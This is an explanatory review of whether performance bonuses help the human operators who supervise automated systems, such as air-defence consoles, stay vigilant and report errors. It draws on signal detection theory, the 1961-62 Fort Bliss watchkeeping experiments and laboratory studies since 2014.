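# Performance pay for the human supervisors of automated systems, and its effects on vigilance and safety culture

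## What supervisors of automated systems do, and what a bonus could change

A supervisor, or operator, of an automated system watches the system and can correct, stop or override it. Supervisors work in air traffic control rooms, nuclear power plants, hospital wards and airport checkpoints, and at military surveillance and air-defence consoles. *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, links the spread of such work to a shift from manual to supervisory control, in which employees rely less on physical skill and spend more time monitoring displays for signs of trouble. Performance pay is money that depends on how well supervisors do this work. An employer might offer it hoping that they will watch more closely, but they may learn to raise the count that earns the money, or keep bad news to themselves.

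An air-defence system, for example, tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and recommends which ones to engage. Its operator compares each recommendation with other available information, such as a flight path or a radio report, and then approves or stops the engagement. The operator can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft by approving a wrong recommendation, or let a missile through by stopping a correct one.

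Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when there is reason to. They add that the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Without both, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A bonus cannot supply those means. For example, it will not help an operator find an error with only a few seconds to decide and a display that does not show why the system classified a track as hostile.

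### Why attention falls during a watch

Vigilance is sustained attention to a display or process in which important events are rare. During the Second World War, British radar observers on patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips that marked German submarines as their watch went on, although they seemed highly motivated. The Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He sat people in front of a blank clock face whose pointer usually moved 0.3 inches each second but occasionally moved 0.6 inches. For two hours, they pressed a key whenever they saw the double jump. Their detections fell sharply from the first half-hour to the second and more slowly after that.

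Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for this fall in detection, or slowing of response, as a watch goes on. Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent it. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field from Dalhousie University. Later experimenters found that even false feedback helps, which See takes as a sign that feedback works mainly through motivation. Motivation therefore matters, but urging people to pay attention seems a poor way to increase it.

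It is unclear how far these findings apply to a weapons console. MITRE's *The Watching*, another review of the research, reports that the wartime declines were steepest where signals were rare, brief, faint and simple. Errors in a good weapon system are certainly rare, but the operator has to detect that a clearly displayed recommendation is wrong, not spot a faint blip. In the closest study that See reviews, published in 1995, Pigeau and colleagues inserted simulated aircraft tracks into the live air picture of NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada. They found no general decline with time on watch, but operators on the shift from midnight to seven in the morning did decline.

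*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) sets out several explanations for why vigilance declines, two of which bear on pay. The resource account holds that attention draws on a limited supply, which a demanding watch uses up faster than it refills. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues had 64 students play quality inspectors for 50 minutes, with 20 parts a minute crossing the screen and one part in 20 damaged. Detections fell, but the students rated the mental workload far above that of sorting cards, so they were working hard rather than doing the job without thinking.

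*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) proposes that people weigh, mostly without noticing, the benefit of staying with a task against the other things they could do with the same attention. The task feels effortful when the alternatives seem more worthwhile, not because a resource has run down. The high workload that Grier and colleagues measured fits this opportunity-cost account about as well as it fits the depletion account, since a watch can feel hard either because attention is running low or because it could be better used elsewhere.

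The accounts predict different effects of a bonus. If operators are using up a limited supply of mental resources, a bonus can persuade them to use more of it, which should raise detections for a while, but performance should still decline, perhaps faster. If operators are weighing whether the task is worth the effort, a large enough reward that stays in view should keep performance up through the whole watch. An experimenter therefore has to measure how performance changes over time as well as its average. Even then the result may be ambiguous, because Hemmerich and colleagues also describe a hybrid proposal in which the brain holds an energy reserve and uses it only when the reward justifies it. Army researchers at Fort Bliss tried paying for watchkeeping in the 1960s.

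### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The number of errors an operator catches is a poor measure of attention, because anyone can catch more by raising the alarm more often. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate attention from readiness to raise the alarm. Each recommendation is either right or wrong, and the operator either reports an error, which here means stopping the engagement, or lets the recommendation pass. Reporting a real error is a hit, and letting one pass is a miss. Reporting an error in a right recommendation is a false alarm, and letting a right recommendation through is a correct pass.

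These outcomes depend on two quantities, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, regardless of how ready they are to report an error. The evidence for the two kinds overlaps, because some right recommendations look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. Researchers write sensitivity as d′ and measure it as the distance between the average evidence for each kind, in standard deviations. On the scale See gives, the two kinds are very difficult to tell apart when d′ is below 1.5 and very easy when it is above 3.5. The criterion is how much evidence of an error the person wants before reporting one. It is expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the recommendation were wrong than if it were right.

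The best criterion depends on the base rate p, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, and on what each outcome is worth. Suppose the evidence is L times likelier under an error. The odds that the recommendation is wrong are then L × p / (1 − p). If it is wrong, reporting secures the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is right, reporting forfeits the value of a correct pass and incurs the cost of a false alarm. Reporting is worthwhile when the odds times the possible gain exceed the possible loss, which happens when L is greater than

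criterion = ((1 − p) / p) × ((value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)),

with costs entered as positive numbers.

Suppose the system is wrong in one of every 1,000 recommendations. If all four outcomes carry equal weight, the second fraction is 1 and the criterion is 999. The operator should then let a recommendation pass unless the evidence is at least 999 times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right. The table shows the expected results for a million recommendations, under the standard assumption that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread.

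| Operator | Criterion | Hits, out of 1,000 errors | False alarms, out of 999,000 correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of 3, all outcomes weigh the same | 999 | about 210 | about 70 |
| d′ of 3, hits and misses weigh 999 times as much as the other outcomes | 1 | about 930 | about 66,700 |
| d′ of 4, all outcomes weigh the same | 999 | about 610 | about 100 |

Changing the values more than quadruples the hits without improving the operator's sensitivity, and it produces about 70 false alarms for every hit. Greater sensitivity nearly triples the hits and adds about 30 false alarms in a million.

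If the operator is paid for each hit, is charged nothing for false alarms, and weighs only money, the top of the second fraction is zero, and so is the criterion. The operator then does best by reporting everything, which would give a perfect catch rate and a battery that never fires. This is an extreme case of gaming, which means raising the measured result without improving what the measure stands for, or while harming it. Real operators care about more than the bonus and would stop well short of reporting everything, but the bonus would still encourage them to report more. A charge for false alarms restrains this. With 100 dollars for a hit and a charge of one dollar for a false alarm, the criterion is about 10.

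People do respond to such payoffs, though not uniformly. A review by See describes two experiments that used points to push observers towards a strict or a loose criterion. In the first, published by Williges in 1971, observers watched a panel for an hour for changes in brightness that lasted slightly too long, and could later exchange their points for cash. The looser payoff produced more false alarms but no more hits. In the second, published by See and three colleagues in 1997, observers spent 40 minutes looking for small increases in the height of a line, and the best performer received 25 dollars. This time the looser payoff increased both hits and false alarms. See attributes the difference to the instructions, because Williges had told his observers how common the signals were, while the later team explained the reward and what it implied for strategy. Since a looser criterion raises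 both hits and false alarms, showing that pay had improved discrimination would require a rise in hits without a rise in false alarms.

These laboratory payoffs would also do less at a weapons console than they might seem to. A typical loose scheme awards 9 points for a hit and deducts 9 for a miss, while a correct pass earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 1. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the best criterion is still a likelihood ratio of 111.

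Whether money can reduce the vigilance decrement depends partly on what causes it. In a 1977 survey, Swets attributed most of the fall in hits to observers applying a stricter criterion for reporting a signal as the watch goes on. They may do so because they expect too many signals at first and then learn how rare they are. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in most of them. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that false alarms in many such tasks are already close to zero and cannot fall further, so a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while. *The vigilance decrement* leaves the dispute open, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that the more recent analyses find a stricter criterion and such lapses to be the robust causes.

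If they are right, a bonus can loosen a criterion that has become too strict and give the operator a reason to keep looking. It cannot make an ambiguous track clearer, which takes training, more time or a better display.

### Overreliance

Overreliance is accepting the machine's output when one's own check would have given a better answer. Unlike the decrement, it can be present from the first minute of a watch. It is also understandable. If the system errs once in 1,000 recommendations, an operator who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time and makes 1,000 mistakes in a million. The careful operator in the first row of the table makes about 860. Checking therefore adds little to overall accuracy, although the rare cases in which it matters are the reason for having an operator.

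Gaube and colleagues instead want appropriate reliance, in which operators intervene on erroneous outputs and trust the system where it functions well. A scheme that pays only for overrides rewards the intervention but not the trust, so it may make operators less likely to accept bad recommendations but more likely to reject good ones.

### Pay for one duty among several

Besides catching errors, operators brief the next shift, help colleagues make sense of confusing situations, write up faults for the engineers and admit their own mistakes. Most of this is hard to count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that paying people for the work that is measured can draw their effort away from the work that isn't. Its opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and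 creative thinking in favour of what the tests measure.

In the formal result, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. A job done without any such care is worthless. The contractor divides effort between punctuality and care, and will do a certain amount of work without any incentive. On a fixed wage, the contractor does not mind how that effort is split and follows the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, time spent on detail costs the contractor money, so all the effort goes into finishing on time. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

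In this argument, the bonus only redirects the contractor's effort, and the contractor is as willing to work as before. The argument therefore does not depend on crowding out, in which a person who is paid by result loses their own sense of duty or interest in the task.

This result rests on strong assumptions: that effort moves freely between the duties, and that the unmeasured duty is indispensable. When Holmstrom and Milgrom relax them, the answer depends on whether the duties compete or help each other. If doing more of one makes the other easier, they find a case for stronger pay on the measured duty. An operator who studies every recommendation closely may well write better fault reports. But writing a report takes time and attention away from the screen, where the next paid catch might appear. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between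 consoles.

They also suggest leaving pay unchanged and putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. For instance, a separate team could review recorded engagements for faults, though it could not report what the operator noticed but didn't mention.

### Forms of pay

A detection bonus pays for each machine error the supervisor catches, which raises the value of a hit and so loosens the criterion. An accuracy bonus pays for each correct final output, whether or not the supervisor contributed to it. Since a correct pass earns as much as a hit under an accuracy bonus, an operator who cares only about the money keeps the criterion at 999 and collects nearly all the bonus by approving every output.

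Penalties take away money, or something else of value, for misses, false alarms or both. In the formula, a fine for a miss has the same effect as an equal bonus for a hit. In a real unit, however, the bonus gives an operator a reason to get the error recorded, while the fine gives a reason to keep it off the record. Team rewards pay a crew for its joint result. They give its members a reason to help one another but also, where the reward depends on a clean record, a reason to keep quiet about errors.

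Flat duty pay is the same for every watch, whatever happens, so it drops out of the formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom favour this kind of fixed wage where an important duty cannot be measured. It may still attract better people to the job and keep them there.

Every scheme except flat pay requires someone to determine afterwards which recommendations were wrong. This can be impossible in combat, because an operator who stops an engagement may never learn what the aircraft was. Employers can avoid this problem by planting known errors among the real outputs.

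### Safety culture

Safety culture is an organisation's shared habits of reporting, discussing and acting on errors. One can judge it by what people report and what happens to them afterwards. Suppose an operator approves firing an interceptor at an aircraft, realises a moment later that the aircraft is friendly, and the interceptor happens to miss. Nobody else knows about the mistake, but a report would let the engineers look for the fault and warn other crews. The operator might receive thanks and a better display for reporting it, or might be reprimanded, lose a bonus and face a crew angry about its team award.

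The pay scheme partly determines what an operator gains or loses by reporting a missed error. A detection bonus pays nothing for the report, since the operator did not catch the error in time, and a penalty for misses reduces the pay of an operator who admits one. If reports then become rarer, a commander cannot tell from the number alone whether crews are making fewer mistakes or admitting fewer. To find out, the commander needs a second count from people whose pay does not depend on it, such as an outside team that reviews the recorded tracks.

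## Army air-defence experiments on paid watchkeeping, 1961 to 1962

As the US Army brought in more automated equipment, more of its soldiers spent their shifts watching scopes and dials. In *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), Army researchers listed 75 positions from the manual of enlisted jobs that seemed to need vigilance, including radar operators, though they expected a closer look to shorten the list drastically. The Army also funded experiments at Fort Bliss, Texas, where it had an air-defence research unit. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments run there between January 1961 and June 1962 on about 600 National Guard trainees. The experiments tested rest breaks, company, feedback, visits from superiors and, in the ninth experiment, money.

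### The ring of lamps

Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth, usually alone, facing a ring of 20 small red lamps. The lamps lit one after another, so a single light seemed to jump around the circle 12 times a minute. Occasionally a lamp failed to light, and the trainee was supposed to press a button when he noticed. He could smoke and shift about as long as he kept his eyes on the display.

At that speed the ring made 14,400 steps an hour. In the experiment on money, 12 of those steps failed, or one in 1,200, close to the error rate of the imagined weapon system in the previous section. The men were looking for a fault in an automatic sequence, so the task was a very simple form of supervising a machine.

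### Twenty cents a signal

Experiment IX compared 20 paid trainees with 20 unpaid controls. After a 20-minute practice run and a short rest, both groups watched the lamps for an hour. Bergum and Lehr told the paid men that they would receive 20 cents for each hit and lose 20 cents for each miss, and that false alarms would not affect their pay. A perfect score earned $2.40, and a man who caught half the signals earned nothing. The men learned their earnings only at the end. After a 20-minute rest, both groups watched for another 90 minutes without pay.

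The paid men did significantly better than the controls for the first 20 minutes but no better for the remaining 40, although the money was still on offer.

Bergum and Lehr analysed raw counts of detections, so the average size of the effect can be calculated from their variance tables. For two equal groups with N scores in total, the between-group sum of squares equals N × (gap / 2)², where the gap is the difference between the group means. Forty men scored over three periods give 120 scores, and the sum of squares for the paid hour is 0.68. The gap is therefore 0.15 of a signal per 20-minute period, in which four signals appeared. This difference of about 4 percentage points, presumably in the paid group's favour, is well within what chance would produce. The same table shows that the lead in the first 20 minutes was at most about 0.9 of a signal out of four.

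Even the early lead is hard to interpret. The paid men may have watched more closely at first, or they may have pressed the button more readily when in doubt. False alarms carried no penalty, so a man who cared only about the money would have pressed at every step. Recorders logged every press, but Bergum and Lehr published only the hits and, for some experiments, the response times.

In the unpaid session, the men who had lost their pay began level with the controls and then fell behind. On average, they caught half a signal fewer out of the six in each half-hour. If the groups were exactly level in the first half-hour, the gap was about three quarters of a signal in each of the other two. Over both sessions, the formerly paid men caught about one signal fewer than the controls out of 30, even assuming the small difference in the paid hour was in their favour. Bergum and Lehr concluded that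 withdrawing the reward had left the men less motivated than men who had never had one, and warned that careless use of rewards could reduce detection overall.

This result, often cited against paying for vigilance, is not very secure. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about two signals per half-hour, so the difference between two groups of 20 has a standard error of about 0.6 of a signal. A deficit of three quarters of a signal is only slightly larger than that. Bergum and Lehr nevertheless report significant deficits in both of the last two half-hours.

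The design also cannot show what caused the later deficit. No group stayed on pay through the second session, so the deficit could come from losing the money or from a delayed effect of the paid hour, such as tiredness. It is consistent with crowding out, but also with simple disappointment. Experiment VIII followed the same timetable with feedback in place of money, and the men who lost their feedback did no worse afterwards than men who had never had it. However, the feedback had not helped them significantly in the first place, so they had little benefit to lose.

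*The role of reward variables in vigilance performance of children*, a 1964 thesis, reports a different pattern. Sixty boys watched a similar ring of 12 lamps in two sessions 24 hours apart. In one session only, some received a chocolate for every correct response and others for half of them. Rewarding every detection produced more detections than rewarding half. But the boys who were rewarded for half their detections in the first session improved in the second, when they received no chocolates. Children are a poor guide to how soldiers would respond, but the result is a reason not to assume that performance always falls when a reward ends.

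### What worked better than money

Bergum and Lehr name two men watching together, spaced rests and supervision as the most effective treatments, and do not include money. The table gives average effects for the treatments where their figures allow a calculation. All except the comparison of displays were calculated from the variance tables using the method above.

| Treatment | Watch, in minutes | Average change in detections, in percentage points | Significant overall? |
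|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, while it lasted | 60 | about +4 | No |
| After pay stopped | 90 | about −8 | No |
| Telling men their practice scores | 135 | about +7 | No |
| Telling men how long the watch would last | 135 | about −13 | No |
| A meter in place of the lamps | two of 45 | +13 | Yes |
| Two men watching jointly | 90 | about +21 | Yes |
| Visits from a superior | 135 | +41 to +44 | Yes |

The watches differed in length and in how often signals appeared, so small differences between rows mean little. Bergum and Lehr also point out that many men in the successful conditions caught every signal, which hides any further improvement. This may have hidden an improvement among the paid men in the first 20 minutes, but it can't explain why they then declined.

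In Experiment XIII, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each supervised man about four times in 135 minutes. The visitor came in when no signal was due, stayed until at least one had occurred, and pointed out any that the man missed. The unsupervised men were told that detecting signals was important but that they could otherwise do as they liked. By the last 25 minutes, the supervised group's detection rate was 46 percentage points higher. The text describes 40 men, but the variance table has data for only 30. The average gap is about 40 percentage points however those 30 were split between the groups.

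Bergum and Lehr also calculate that the supervised men made about 36% as many errors as the unsupervised men. Together with the gap between the groups, this implies that the supervised men caught roughly three quarters of the signals and the unsupervised men about a third. The unsupervised men therefore did very badly, and supervision may have helped partly by stopping men from giving up on a dull task.

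A visit combined the presence of a superior, immediate feedback on a miss and a break in the monotony, so it is hard to tell which of these helped. Bergum and Lehr think that threat mattered most. They rank three experiments by how threatening the other person in the room was (a fellow trainee, then an experimenter, then a military superior) and find that errors fell as the threat rose. But the experimenter condition came from a separate British study of 1953, and the experiments differed in other ways. The colonel was presumably more threatening than the sergeant, yet the effects of their visits did not differ significantly, though each of them visited only 10 men.

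Bergum and Lehr let some pairs of men talk about the signals and scored each pair as a unit. Having two observers could explain why these pairs did better than men working alone. If each man independently catches 70% of signals, at least one of the two will catch 91%, even if neither is more attentive than before. When pairs shared a booth but could not discuss signals, the individual members did not do significantly better than men working alone. *Vigilance performance as a function of paired monitoring* (Bergum and Lehr, 1962) reports two of these comparisons, at 24 and 6 signals an hour, with no overall benefit at either rate. However, the two partners' scores were strongly correlated, at 0.71 and 0.77. Good watchkeepers may have kept their partners alert and poor ones may have distracted theirs, which would matter for a crew on a team bonus.

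Rest was the most dependable treatment. Men who took a 10-minute break outside the booth after each half-hour maintained a high, almost constant detection rate through 90 minutes of watching, whether signals were frequent or rare, while detection declined among men who worked without breaks.

Changing the display also improved detection more than paying the men did. In Experiment VII, men watching the lamps caught 82.2% of signals, and men watching a meter whose pointer swung away from zero caught 94.9%. To produce the same improvement, a bonus for watching the lamps would have had to make the men strain to notice what the meter made obvious.

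Experiment XIV tested four combinations of the best treatments over 150 minutes. Supervised pairs did best, followed by supervised pairs with rests, unsupervised pairs with rests, and single men with both supervision and rests. Performance declined only slightly in all four groups, and the differences between them were not significant. Rests probably added little to the supervised pairs because the two men took them separately, leaving one man watching alone 40% of the time. Bergum and Lehr did not include pay in any combination, so the series cannot show whether it would have improved a well-organised watch.

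### Pay together with feedback

The paid men at Fort Bliss could not see their earnings rise or fall, so they may have lost track of what their attention was worth. Sipowicz, Ware and Baker (1962) found that reward and feedback worked best together.

*Effects of Visual and Auditory Knowledge of Results and Reward on Vigilance* describes a 1974 experiment with similar results. For three hours, 72 people monitored a simulated radar-type cathode-ray screen. All of them were paid, but only some were paid according to their performance. Performance pay and feedback each raised the probability of detection, and performance pay with visual feedback worked best. Because the comparison group was paid too, the benefit of performance pay must have come from tying the money to results, not just from receiving money.

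These results make the failure of pay in Experiment IX look less general. Fort Bliss had also tested feedback alone, in Experiment VIII, where a green lamp lit for each hit and a red one for each miss. One group got this feedback on all signals and another on a random half of them. Both did somewhat better than men without feedback, but not significantly. Nobody at Fort Bliss tried the lamps and the 20 cents together.

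The combination might work for at least two reasons. Feedback tells people what they are missing and reminds them that each signal counts. Diaz and Hancock (2025) describe how researchers have varied the frequency and accuracy of feedback to study its effects. The reminder matters because, according to the opportunity-cost account of the decrement, a reward sustains attention only if people keep it in mind. Experiment IX did not meet that condition, so its result is only weak evidence against the account. Supervision may have done so well because an officer who points out a miss also gives feedback with something at stake.

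Researchers have also tied non-cash rewards to vigilance. A 1969 study made course credit depend on monitoring performance. For a soldier, the nearest equivalent would be a promotion or a good evaluation, which could matter far more than $2.40 but take much longer to arrive.

### From the lamps to a weapons console

Like modern operators, the soldiers training at Fort Bliss watched an automatic process that rarely failed and had little to do until it did. Their incentive was real but modest, comparable to a small bonus. Its effect faded early, so a bonus scheme's results in its first few shifts may not last.

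The trainees only had to notice when a lamp failed to flash, a gap that lasted a fraction of a second. The operator of an air-defence system usually has longer to look at a track, but must decide whether the machine has classified it correctly. Closer attention will catch a missing flash, but an operator can watch a wrongly classified aircraft closely and still believe the label. The trainees were also beginners who served for one morning or afternoon, so the experiments cannot show what happens when a bonus becomes an expected part of someone's wages over months or years.

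The greatest difference is the consequence of a false alarm. The Fort Bliss trainees lost nothing by pressing the button unnecessarily, while an operator who wrongly stops an engagement may let a missile through. Charging the trainees one cent per false alarm would have changed the incentive considerably, raising the best criterion from zero to about 30.

Penalties can also discourage people from looking. *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were penalised for each observation that found nothing went on to make far fewer observations. An operator who radios another unit about a suspicious track and learns that the machine was right has done the job properly. Charging operators only for wrongly stopping an engagement would not penalise that check, but charging them for every query would lead them to stop asking.

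The trainees could not hide a missed signal, because the experimenters knew when every signal occurred and a paper tape recorded whether each man responded. A man who missed a signal lost his 20 cents whether or not he admitted it. The experiments therefore tested only how pay affects watching, not how it affects what people report when only they know about a mistake.

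## Laboratory tests of money and sustained attention since 2014

The paid trainees at Fort Bliss did better than the unpaid ones for 20 minutes and then lost their lead. Since 2014, psychologists have studied the question with faster computer tasks and have distinguished two possible effects of a bonus. It could raise average performance over a watch, or it could slow the decline during it. An employer needs to know which effect a bonus has, because an operator who performs better throughout but declines just as fast is still at their worst in the last hour, when a friendly aircraft is as likely to appear as at any other time.

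### A higher average and the same decline

Michael Esterman's laboratory in Boston uses a task that tires people quickly. Photographs of cities and mountains fade into one another every 0.8 seconds. Nine in ten show a city, and participants press a key for each city but not for mountains. Pressing soon becomes a habit, so participants whose attention lapses tend to press at a mountain or in an uneven rhythm.

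In an experiment published in 2014, the laboratory compared four groups of about 18 people. One group had no incentive, one could shorten the session by performing well, one earned money for performance, and one earned money and occasionally saw the running total. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) reports that the rewarded participants told the scenes apart better than the unrewarded ones and pressed more evenly. But performance fell in all four groups, at rates that did not differ significantly.

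Showing people their earnings did not stop the decline either, which counts against the idea that a bonus will sustain attention if people can keep seeing it. But the researchers had chosen groups of 18 to detect a difference of 1.18 standard deviations, which is very large, so they could have missed a moderate slowing of the decline.

### One large loss instead of many small ones

When participants lose a little money for each error, the amount still at stake shrinks as the session goes on. Esterman and colleagues suspected that this was why attention drifted, and in 2016 they tried to hold the stake constant. Participants began each session with $18. Under one rule, they lost 25 cents for each mountain at which they pressed. Under the other, they lost all $18 if they pressed at one mountain, which was marked by a green outline when it appeared. The experimenters said that this mountain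 could come at any time, but they always showed it after ten minutes and analysed only the performance before it. To stop participants from avoiding losses by never pressing, both rules also made them lose the money if they had failed to press for the city just before the mountain.

The table shows the average change in d′, the measure of sensitivity, for each minute of the task. Each group did two sessions.

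| People | First session | Change in d′ per minute | Second session | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 (not significant) |
| 17 | One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 18 | No pay | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 (not significant) |
| 18 | One large loss | −0.03 (not significant) | One large loss | +0.02 (not significant) |

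These declines are steep. At 0.08 a minute, d′ drops from roughly 3 by about 0.8 in ten minutes. The three groups that faced the large loss in their second session (54 people) held steady on average. The group that faced small losses in its second session still declined, so practice alone probably does not explain the result.

The large loss did not reliably help beginners. Two groups faced it in their first session under the same rule, but performance declined by 0.11 a minute in one and 0.03 in the other. That gap is as large as the apparent benefit of the large loss in the group that started with small losses, so groups of this size can differ by that much for no known reason. Across all 35 beginners, the decline was about 0.07 a minute, similar to that of people facing small losses. Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task makes extra demands on working memory, or that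 people have to do it once before they can judge how to spread their attention.

The stake was also less constant than it looks. The session lasted 12 minutes and contained about 90 mountains. If a participant knew this and thought each remaining mountain was equally likely to be the costly one, pressing at the next mountain would cost 20 cents on average at the start, about the same as under the small-loss rule. After ten minutes, with 15 mountains left, it would cost $1.20. The large loss may therefore have worked because the incentive grew rather than because it stayed the same.

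Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable high stake could help people doing short, well-practised tasks, such as screening baggage, reading medical scans or checking passports. Trained weapons operators are also well practised, but $18 for ten minutes is $108 an hour, and the experiment did not test how people perform once the costly event has passed. An operator who could lose a whole bonus over one miss would also have a strong reason to hide the miss, which participants in the laboratory could not do.

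### A surprise offer after an hour

Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability*, had people do a task for 80 minutes without a scheduled break and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). A line appeared every two seconds. One in five was short, and participants pressed a button when they saw a short one. The experimenters had adjusted the length of the short lines so that each person initially caught about 80% of them. The analysis excludes nine of the 30 participants, mainly because of faulty recordings.

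Accuracy fell for about half an hour and then levelled off. After 60 minutes, a message offered €30 to anyone who beat at least 65% of the other participants over the final 20 minutes. Participants had not known a bonus was coming and were otherwise receiving €7 an hour or course credit.

The offer brought their self-rated motivation back to about its starting level, where it roughly stayed. Their dislike of the task eased but remained above its starting level. Accuracy regained a little under half of what it had lost in the next ten minutes, then fell to its lowest point of the session in the last ten. Response times did not change significantly after the offer.

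The brain recordings also showed a partial recovery. The timing of the brain's response to each line became less regular during the first hour, then more regular again after the offer. An earlier visual response weakened during that hour and did not recover, but Reteig and colleagues think it may have weakened simply because people got used to the lines.

Hits rose by about eight percentage points after the offer, while false alarms, at around 3% or less, did not rise. One would expect this pattern if the money made people more attentive rather than only readier to press. Reteig and colleagues acknowledge Thomson and colleagues' objection about tasks with so few false alarms. The objection matters less for the recovery than for the decline, because false alarms had plenty of room to rise and should have done so if people had only become readier to press.

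A bigger weakness is that everyone received the offer, so there was no control group. The message also gave people a pause of up to a minute. Reteig and colleagues doubt that the pause explains the recovery, because Ross and colleagues found in 2014 that a one-minute break helped on a similar task after 20 minutes but not after 30. The prize may also explain part of the final drop, because anyone who felt sure of finishing outside the top 35% had no financial reason to keep trying.

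Two other experiments found that late offers help. *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra* (2020) describes a 140-minute visual task that offered money both early and late. The money improved accuracy and speed and reduced missed responses only in the late period, when performance had already deteriorated. At Fort Bliss, by contrast, pay helped only at the start. One difference is that the Fort Bliss trainees knew about their pay from the beginning, so it was no longer new to them when they became tired.

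*Age differences in motivation drive performance* (Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 students and 25 people aged 60 to 85, with hypotheses registered in advance. The participants pressed a key for every digit except 3 and 6. For 25 minutes, the computer adjusted the pace to keep each person near 92% accuracy. The experimenters then told them the experiment was over, but after a break announced another five minutes, with £50 for the person in each age group who improved most. Both groups became more accurate, but the students improved much more. The older participants had reported more interest in the task beforehand and said the prize motivated them less.

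The prize averaged only about £2 a person, so people can respond to small incentives. But this experiment too had no unpaid comparison group, and the break may account for some of the gain. The break is less likely to explain the age difference, unless young people also recover faster. If the age difference reflects motivation, a bonus might have the least effect on staff who already care most about the work.

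### Time off, goals and points

Robison (2018), in *Regulating Mind-Wandering and Sustained Attention with Goal-Setting, Feedback, and Incentives*, tested people's alertness for about 30 minutes. They watched a stopped clock on a screen and pressed a key as soon as it started to run, after random waits of two to ten seconds. In separate experiments, he gave them goals, gave them feedback, or offered them cash or early release as an incentive.

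Feedback improved performance and reduced mind-wandering, with or without a goal. A difficult goal helped only compared with no specific goal. Neither cash nor early release affected performance, although people working for early release said they felt more motivated and alert, and their minds wandered less. An employer who judged such a scheme by how engaged staff said they felt would have wrongly concluded that it improved performance. Performance declined over time in every experiment, according to the University of Texas at Arlington, which publicised the later journal version (UTA, 2021).

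Early release worked better in a later test. Garner, Shuman and Robison (2024), in *Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention*, told some participants that the length of the session would depend partly on their performance. In two experiments, response times lengthened less with this incentive than without it. The incentive group also reported steadier motivation and alertness. Garner and colleagues calculate that the steadier alertness accounts for the smaller slowdown, though people may also have felt more alert because they could tell they were doing well.

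This conflicts with the 2014 Boston experiment, where a similar promise of a shorter session did not change the decline. The results could differ because the Boston groups were small, or because the Boston researchers measured accuracy and the evenness of responses while Garner and colleagues measured speed. Even in Garner and colleagues' study, the incentive slowed the decline but did not stop it, and it would be awkward to use at a weapons console. An operator cannot leave early unless someone else takes over, so the reward would probably have to be time off later, which is more distant than the end of a half-hour session.

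Points with no cash value can also slow the decline in performance. Robison and Nguyen (2023) turned the same kind of test into a race against two computerised opponents. People responded faster, and their performance declined less, than on the standard version. Awarding points during the race made no further difference. Without the opponents, performance declined less among people who received points than among those who did not. Part of a bonus scheme's effect may therefore come from keeping score, which an employer could do without paying for results. People who care about a score may still game it.

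### Rewards that have nothing to do with attention

A bonus might improve attention because it gives people more to gain from paying attention, or because receiving any reward makes them more alert. *Rewards Transiently and Automatically Enhance Sustained Attention* (Trach, deBettencourt and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities by rewarding people for something other than paying attention.

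In their first experiment, 28 students reported the colour of shapes that changed every 0.8 seconds. One colour appeared 90% of the time, so anyone responding by habit would get the rarer colour wrong. After an average of about 20 seconds, the shapes turned black and the student chose one. One shape had an 80% chance of winning a point and the other a 20% chance, and the chances switched three times during the session. The points had no cash value and did not depend on performance in the colour task.

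Even so, the students were more attentive for several seconds after winning a point than after failing to win one. A second experiment found the same effect, and the two involved 161 people in total. In a third, with 135 people, the effect appeared even when participants received rewards without making a choice. Because the comparison is between winning and not winning, it does not show whether winning raised attention or disappointment lowered it.

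This makes other experiments that reward people during a task harder to interpret, since some of the benefit may have nothing to do with the payment rule. The effect would not help a weapons operator much. Trach and colleagues gave feedback about twice a minute, while an operator who catches one error in a shift would get only a few seconds of extra alertness, just after the error that mattered. Paying more often would require rewarding something other than real catches.

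Trach and colleagues cite Robison's published study as a replication of the benefits of performance-based rewards. But Robison found that cash did not improve performance, which gives that claim little support. The literature is more mixed than such summaries suggest, and there appears to be no meta-analysis of these incentive experiments that settles the average size of the effect.

### Money compared with rest

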